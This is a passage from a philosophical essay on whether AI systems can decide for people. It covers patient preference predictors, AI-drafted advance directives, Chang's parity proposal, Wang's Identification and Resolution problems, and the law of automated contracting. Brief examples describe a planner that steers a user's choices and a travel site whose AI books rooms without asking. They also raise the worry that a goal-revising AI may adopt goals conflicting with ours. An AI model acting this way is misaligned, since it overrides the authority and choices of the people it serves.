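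Patients may care who decides. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of these patients would prefer their surrogates to make decisions. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 17% to 90%, but some patients clearly have this preference. If a woman wants her son to decide, doctors who overrule him go against her wishes, even if they rely on a more accurate prediction of what she would choose.

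Another critic, Annoni, objects that even a prediction based on the right reasons is not a decision. He thinks respect for autonomy requires "some specific act of self-determination" by the patient. Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy involves more than giving people what they prefer, but they think it is a matter of degree. On this view, following a patient's directive respects her more than following a prediction, and following a prediction respects her more than ignoring what she would have wanted. In Enoch's terms, a good prediction can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty.

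### Searching for the patient's own words

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 has no useful role. She imagines a woman left unconscious and brain-damaged by a car crash, who will be completely paralysed if life support saves her. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and serious conversation, the woman told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being completely paralysed. Her family and doctors should read that conversation. Training a model on it would only hide when she said this, to whom, and whether she was joking.

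If she never wrote anything relevant, the P4 would still give an answer, but one based on patterns in what other people have written. The answer might even be in her own style, and her family could easily mistake it for her view. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that the most relevant data will be sparse for most people, so this could be the usual situation.

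Marchegiani thinks the most realistic case is one with mixed evidence. For most of her life the woman belonged to a church that forbids withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and she often defended this teaching to her family. Recently she told a friend that she was having doubts, but she went on telling her family what they expected to hear. A P4 would probably predict the view she had expressed more often.

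Marchegiani therefore proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's messages and records and show her family and doctors the relevant passages word for word, with the date and source of each. They could see that the doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend. But they might also see evidence of an affair, or things her friends had told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person with a duty of confidentiality could read the results first.

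A retriever would be better than a P4 when the patient has said something clear. But Marchegiani's argument is less convincing when many remarks each have a slight bearing on the decision. Suppose a man never mentioned life support, but often wrote that he hated depending on nurses after an operation and that he longed to see his grandchildren grow up. Neither remark settles what he would want, so his family will need some idea of what people who feel this way tend to choose. Ahn and colleagues found that a simple statistical model trained on other people's answers got two to three times as much out of a person's records as the language model did. Marchegiani could rightly reply that this brings back the reliance on other people that the P4 was supposed to avoid, but a daughter weighing her father's remarks also relies on what she knows about other people.

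### Drafts that a patient can sign

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no guidance, but they want at least as much effort to go into making such cases rarer. They give two reasons for preferring a directive to a prediction. One is that a directive is better evidence, because the patient has thought about the question and answered it. Ahn and colleagues' comparison supports this. People's earlier answers were much more informative about their later answers than the model's predictions were, though the two sets of answers were usually only about four weeks apart.

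The other reason is that a directive is a decision as well as evidence of what the patient would choose. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". If a woman signs a refusal of resuscitation and her doctors resuscitate her anyway, they have overridden her decision, whereas doctors who go against a prediction may only have misjudged what she would have wanted.

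Earp and colleagues are less hopeful about directives. They note that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write them, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead affects decisions at the end of life or makes patients more likely to get the care they want. Funer and Hempeler agree that the record is mixed, but they think better tools could help. Some apps already let people explore imaginary situations before they record their wishes, and electronic records can make a directive available to any hospital that needs it. A proposed tool would show a user what proportion of people like her would choose resuscitation, to help her think about her own choice.

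Both groups see promise in using a P4 before the patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with suggesting that it could fill in a draft directive for the person to approve or change.

This would have helped the teacher with dementia. Suppose that in her last competent year, her doctor shows her a draft, written by a model trained on decades of her letters, stating that she doesn't want antibiotics if she catches pneumonia while she has advanced dementia. The draft is only a predicted commitment. She says that she used to think so, but that she now enjoys sitting in the garden too much. She changes the draft to accept antibiotics for as long as she seems to enjoy her days. When she signs it, she makes an actual commitment, because she consents to the treatment in advance. When she later gets pneumonia, her son doesn't have to work out whether to imagine her at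 fifty or at the end of her competent life.

When an AI drafts a refusal of treatment by predicting what a patient would want, her signature matters even if she changes nothing. A doctor who disregarded the unsigned draft would be ignoring some evidence about her wishes, but if she had signed it, he would be overriding her refusal. If a stroke leaves her unable to choose before she sees the draft, it remains a prediction, though her son may still have good reason to follow it.

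Showing her the draft also lets her check the prediction while she can still say if it is wrong. Her corrections could help her doctors judge how far to trust the same model on questions the directive doesn't cover. If her later messages no longer fit what she signed, the model could prompt her to revise it while she is still able to.

But a tired or frightened patient may sign whatever her doctor gives her. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools may push people towards particular choices or oversimplify difficult ones. If patients approve nearly every draft, the drafts might be accurate, or patients might only be deferring to them, as Ana might have deferred to any forecast about her degree. As a precaution, the patient could answer the most important questions before she sees the draft, so that it doesn't influence those answers. Her doctor could then discuss with her any differences between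 her answers and the draft.

No directive can cover everything that might happen. The teacher could add that if something unexpected comes up, her doctors should consult the model, or that they should ask her son instead. Earp and colleagues think doctors should normally use a P4 if they know the patient wanted them to. Suppose she chooses the model, and it later predicts that she would refuse dialysis. She still hasn't refused dialysis, but she has given her doctors permission to act on the prediction.

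## AI that chooses for people who can choose for themselves

An unconscious patient needs someone else to choose her treatment, but people increasingly use AI systems to make choices they could make themselves. Whether they lose anything by doing so depends on why they wanted to choose.

### Why people want to choose

T. M. Scanlon discussed this question in *The Significance of Choice* (1988). People in a restaurant usually want to choose their own meal because they know fairly well what they will enjoy. Scanlon called this the *instrumental* value of choosing. This value depends on the circumstances. A diner who is drunk or can't read the menu may do better if a friend orders for her.

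Choosing can also have *demonstrative* value. Scanlon wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would probably like it more if she chose it, because a present from him would mean more if his choice expressed his feelings about her. Finally, choosing can have *symbolic* value. If people normally make a certain choice for themselves, not being allowed to make it can be demeaning because it suggests incompetence.

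Suppose Omar's phone runs an AI model that has read ten years of his messages. It correctly predicts that if he spent Saturday in the shops, he would buy his wife, Leila, a green scarf, so it orders the scarf. Omar gets the present he would have bought and has his Saturday free. But if he mainly wants Leila to like her present, he should ask for a prediction of her tastes instead. If she likes six in ten of the presents he picks, she will also like six in ten of those chosen by a model that predicts his choices perfectly, while a model that predicts her tastes might choose eight in ten that she likes.

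The scarf has less demonstrative value than one he had picked himself. Leila might be touched to learn what he would have bought, but he hasn't spent any time thinking about what to give her. He could recover much of this value if the AI only suggested the scarf and he then remembered that she had lost a green one on their honeymoon. The suggestion doesn't need to be accurate, since he may think about Leila even more carefully before rejecting a bad one.

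The symbolic value depends more on who decided to use the AI than on how accurate it is. If Omar asked it to choose, nobody has demeaned him. But if the phone company orders presents for all its married customers because they tend to forget, he might reasonably feel insulted, however good the scarf is. Customs matter too. If nearly everyone let AI choose the presents they give, he might no longer mind, though Leila might still wish he had picked the scarf himself.

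People don't always want to choose. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that it is sometimes good if autonomous machines leave nobody clearly responsible for what happens. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two equally urgent patients might be relieved if a machine chose between them.

### Chang's proposal

Some technologists want AI only to advise people and never to choose for them. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang thinks it is too late for this, since algorithms already decide what news people see and whether they qualify for a mortgage. She would rather make such systems safer by bringing people in at the right moments. There are already several ways to do this. For instance, an autonomous weapon may need a person to launch it, or a person may be able to abort its next action.

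Chang proposes that AI should recognise when options are on a par. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, quotes her conclusion that a machine facing such a choice should halt and wait for human input. The person can then commit to one option and so give herself a will-based reason to choose it.

Chang says that a machine may toss a coin when a choice is hard because of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not when the options are on a par. The proposal therefore relies on her disputed claim that hard choices aren't just cases of vagueness. Someone who rejects that claim could still want AI to leave important choices to people, for the reasons Scanlon gives.

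In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), a student journalist asks Chang how much harm AI could do by choosing between options when neither is better. Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a certain person or move to a certain city. These choices needn't be bad, but a child who always goes along with them becomes the person her parents wanted and never uses her own ability to commit.

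This is a loss, though perhaps a smaller one than Chang suggests. A daughter whose parents push her into medicine may commit to it years later, and Ana could do the same with a career an AI picked for her. The AI would do more harm if it told her that law scored 81 and philosophy 79. She might then think her reasons favoured law, and never realise that she could have settled the matter herself.

Chang is trying to build systems that avoid this. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes, funded by a British government grant for AI safety. The team is using simplified models to develop tools that identify hard choices. In recruitment, for example, if two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, whose members discuss which values matter most for the job. Their answer decides who gets the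 job and changes how the system evaluates later candidates.

The team is also developing a prototype app for personal decisions, using large language models. A user describes a choice she faces, and the app assesses whether it is hard. If so, it takes her through the values at stake and asks about commitments she might make to resolve it. The app leaves the commitment to her, but it chooses which values to mention and in what order. If Ana's options are on a par, even a slight emphasis on financial security might tip her towards law.

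### Can an optimiser find a choice hard?

Wang agrees with Chang that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices, but thinks she doesn't explain why in enough technical detail. An agent with several goals often combines them into a single score. For example, software that steers a self-driving car may score each possible path for safety, comfort and progress, multiply these scores by weights that engineers chose, and take the path with the best total. Each path then ranks as better than, worse than or equal to any other, so the software never classes a choice as hard.

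An agent can instead discard any option that another option beats on at least one goal and matches on the rest. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, and left policymakers to choose from those that remained. But the method can keep options that are easy to choose between. If one policy would save a thousand lives and another would save £10, it keeps both, since each is better in one respect. It also can't distinguish options that are equally good from options that are hard to compare. Wang calls the failure of both methods the *Identification Problem*.

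He suggests a remedy based on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory that a choice is hard when it is permissible to prefer either option. An agent could contain several reasonable scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model gives the same option the highest score, the agent chooses it; otherwise, it treats the choice as hard.

Suppose an AI adviser gives law 9 for financial security and 4 for intellectual interest, and gives philosophy 5 and 8. With equal weights, both careers score 6.5, so even a tiny pay rise would make law better. Now suppose the adviser uses two models, one giving security 40% of the weight and the other giving it 60%:

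| Career | Security, interest | Score if security counts for 40% | Score if security counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 5, 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Law | 9, 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Law with a small pay rise | 9.2, 4 | 6.08 | 7.12 |
| Law with more interesting work | 9, 6 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The models rank law and philosophy differently, and the small pay rise doesn't change this. Both rank law higher only if the work becomes much more interesting. Chang's small-improvement argument describes this pattern.

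However, someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the models gave security between 40% and 49% of the weight, they would all prefer philosophy, and the adviser would never tell Ana that she faced a hard choice. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and doesn't test it. The idea also fits the view that hard choices are vague at least as well as it fits parity, so Chang might say that it detects vagueness rather than parity.

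Large language models complicate the argument, because they can already say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model recommending Lisbon over Barcelona is only playing the part of someone choosing a holiday, and has no interest of its own in sunshine or architecture. Wang may be right, but Chang's proposal doesn't seem to require a model that really chooses. If an AI agent that books holidays reliably stops to ask Ana about the choices she would find hard, it doesn't matter to her whether the agent finds them hard too.

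Wang doubts that such an agent could be reliable. People's choices rarely show whether they found two options equal, found them incommensurable or were just uncertain, and few people could accurately label their own choices this way. But researchers could ask a simpler question, such as whether adding £1,000 to one option would settle the choice. If not, the options probably weren't equally good. The answer still wouldn't show whether the person was uncertain, so Wang's doubt is partly justified.

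Wang also objects that halting is often impractical. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on every journey, and it would be dangerous to keep handing them to a passenger. He thinks tossing a coin is fine for a choice like the one between Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang's proposal is therefore more convincing for careers and hiring than for traffic.

### Could AI make the commitment?

Even an agent that could identify hard choices would face what Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. To resolve a hard choice, in his sense, is to deliberate until you prefer an option you didn't prefer before. People do this by reconsidering what they want. If Sartre's student deliberated and then joined the Free French, he would have changed himself in a way that tossing a coin wouldn't have changed him. An AI agent can pick at random, but Wang argues that it can't revise its own goals as people do. Some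 systems modify their own objectives, but only within limits that their human designers have set.

Wang isn't sure that we should want AI to overcome this problem, because a system that can change its goals may adopt ones that conflict with ours. Overcoming it also wouldn't solve Ana's problem, because even if an AI agent revised its own goals and came to prefer philosophy for her, she would still have no will-based reason to become a philosopher.

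Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022) that robots can't make commitments in Chang's sense. A robot may end up doing one thing instead of another, but it has no will to exercise and no authority over a life of its own, so its choices don't create reasons the way people's promises and commitments do.

Laitinen and Sahlgren give several reasons to doubt that designers could commit on the robot's behalf by programming it to favour one kind of option whenever two kinds are on a par. A robot that always ranks originality above reliability doesn't recognise the choice between them as hard. The rule may also create new hard choices. For example, a hiring committee might commit to originality in March, and in April find it hard to choose between an original candidate and an exceptionally reliable one.

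They also question whether designers have the right to settle such matters. Nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. Someone who rigs a voting machine controls the result without exercising the voters' power to decide.

Users are in a better position, since the choices are theirs. Laitinen and Sahlgren allow that a user could adjust a robot's settings to fit her values, or that a delivery robot could stop and phone her. They think settings will always leave some hard choices open, and that a robot that has to phone isn't fully autonomous. But people can live with both limitations. If Ana tells her AI agent to take the morning flight whenever two flights are on a par, she has made an actual commitment that will settle many small choices. She can ask it to phone her about the others.

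### Learning how a person commits

A defender of prediction could reply that no one needs to phone Ana, because a good enough model could learn how she commits, including which values she tends to stand behind when her reasons run out. Wang accepts that, with enough good data, AI could in principle imitate how people respond to hard choices.

Ana's past choices may not provide such data. Suppose she went to Lisbon last year. She may have preferred it to Barcelona, picked it at random, or found the choice hard and then committed to Lisbon. Wang points out that the booking looks the same in all three cases. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains why this matters for systems that try to infer people's values from their choices. If Alice chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet and likes pie even more with cream, standard models predict that she will tend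 to choose pie with cream over sorbet. But if pie and sorbet are on a par for her, she may well choose the sorbet.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes a language model that helps patients decide whether to consent to treatment. A patient would first see her doctor, then discuss the treatment with the model at home for as long as she liked. The model would write a report of her questions and worries, and the doctor would go over it with her before asking for her consent. Over time, the model could build a profile of how she makes decisions, such as whether she thinks in numbers or stories.

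This arrangement leaves the decision to the patient. But Allen and colleagues recognise that a model like this could subtly steer her. If it does, it will affect the choices it learns from.

Suppose Ana likes climbing and playing in an orchestra, and the two are on a par for her. Left alone, she would spend about half her weekends on each. An AI planner observes her for ten weekends, and she happens to climb on six of them. It infers that she prefers climbing and starts suggesting it first. Ana is usually tired on Fridays and accepts the top suggestion 80% of the time. Over the next 100 weekends she climbs about 80 times, which brings her total to 86 weekends out of 110, or 78%. The planner's predictions are right about 80% of the time, and it seems to have learned that she prefers climbing. If she had happened to play in the orchestra on six of the first ten weekends, it would have reached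 the opposite conclusion with the same confidence.

The planner's designers could detect this by sometimes asking Ana what she wants to do before showing her any suggestions. If she still chose climbing only half the time, they would know that the planner had created most of the pattern it was predicting. But after two years of climbing, she may have climbing friends and stronger arms, and may really prefer it. The planner's prediction would then be correct, though partly because of its early mistake. Hard choices are especially vulnerable to this because neither option is clearly better, so a small push can decide between them.

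Suppose the designers avoid all these problems, and the planner correctly predicts in March that Ana would commit to philosophy in June if left to decide for herself. If it enrols her in March, she no longer gets to make the decision it predicted. She may commit to philosophy anyway, or she may resent the planner and drop out.

### Delegating a contract

An AI agent can also act on a person's instructions. Suppose Ana tells her agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for up to £150 a night, and it accepts a hotel's offer of a room for £120. She hasn't seen the hotel, but she has actually committed to the booking, because she authorised the agent to make it. A human travel agent could have done the same.

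The AI agent may have predicted which hotel she would like, but its permission to spend her money doesn't come from that prediction. If she hates the hotel, she still has to pay for the night. A travel website's AI might instead book the room in her name without asking, because it is 99% sure she would want it. Even if it is right, she owes the hotel nothing, just as the garden owner owes nothing to the neighbour who weeded without permission.

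The law has dealt with automated contracts for decades. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for American states. Its preface explains that the actions of "electronic agents" bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviews a particular transaction. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, which applies the Act to shopping agents that buy the wrong thing, says that 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. Under the version in West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

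The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. They also foresaw that AI might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the Act accordingly if that happened.

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a basis for their own laws. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that may help to identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. Ana would probably count as the user when her own agent books a hotel. She probably wouldn't if the travel website booked one without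 asking her, though she might benefit from the room.

The guide avoids saying that automated systems make "decisions", because this might imply they have an independent will. It also separates attribution from liability. A court that attributes a booking to Ana may still have to apply other rules to decide what she owes.

Work on these rules continues. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could include in their contracts, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. UNCITRAL (2026) is compiling the provisions of its six main texts on electronic commerce, including the Model Law.

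### When the agent does something unexpected

Suppose Ana's agent malfunctions and books 100 rooms. She never meant to, and Owens holds that nobody can promise by accident. But under the Model Law, a court can't refuse to attribute an action to the user just because the result was unexpected. The guide starts from the principle that people who use automated systems in trade bear the risk of what those systems do. That principle is closer to Atiyah's view that a person may be bound by what her behaviour reasonably suggests.

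An optional article adds an exception to this rule. The hotel can't rely on the booking if Ana couldn't reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. A hotel that receives an order for 100 rooms from one tourist should probably check with her. If the agent had booked two rooms instead of one, the hotel might have no reason to suspect a mistake, and Ana might have to pay for both unless another rule excused her.

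The law can therefore hold Ana to a contract she didn't intend, but it does so because she chose to use the agent, not because anyone predicted she would have agreed. Her choice may still have been careless. If she clicks through terms that let a company buy "anything you would want", she appears to consent but may have little idea what she is consenting to. The more an instruction leaves to prediction, the more important it is that she can set a spending limit, see what the agent is about to buy, and cancel.

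There are also commitments she can't delegate. Her agent can apply to a philosophy department and pay the deposit, and she will then owe the university its fees. But on Chang's view, the agent can't give her a will-based reason to be a philosopher by willing it for her. Jill wants Jack to resolve that she is the one, and she wouldn't be satisfied if he told his agent to do it for him. Omar can likewise authorise his phone to buy whatever he would have chosen for Leila, but although his contract with the shop will be valid, he still won't have chosen the scarf himself.
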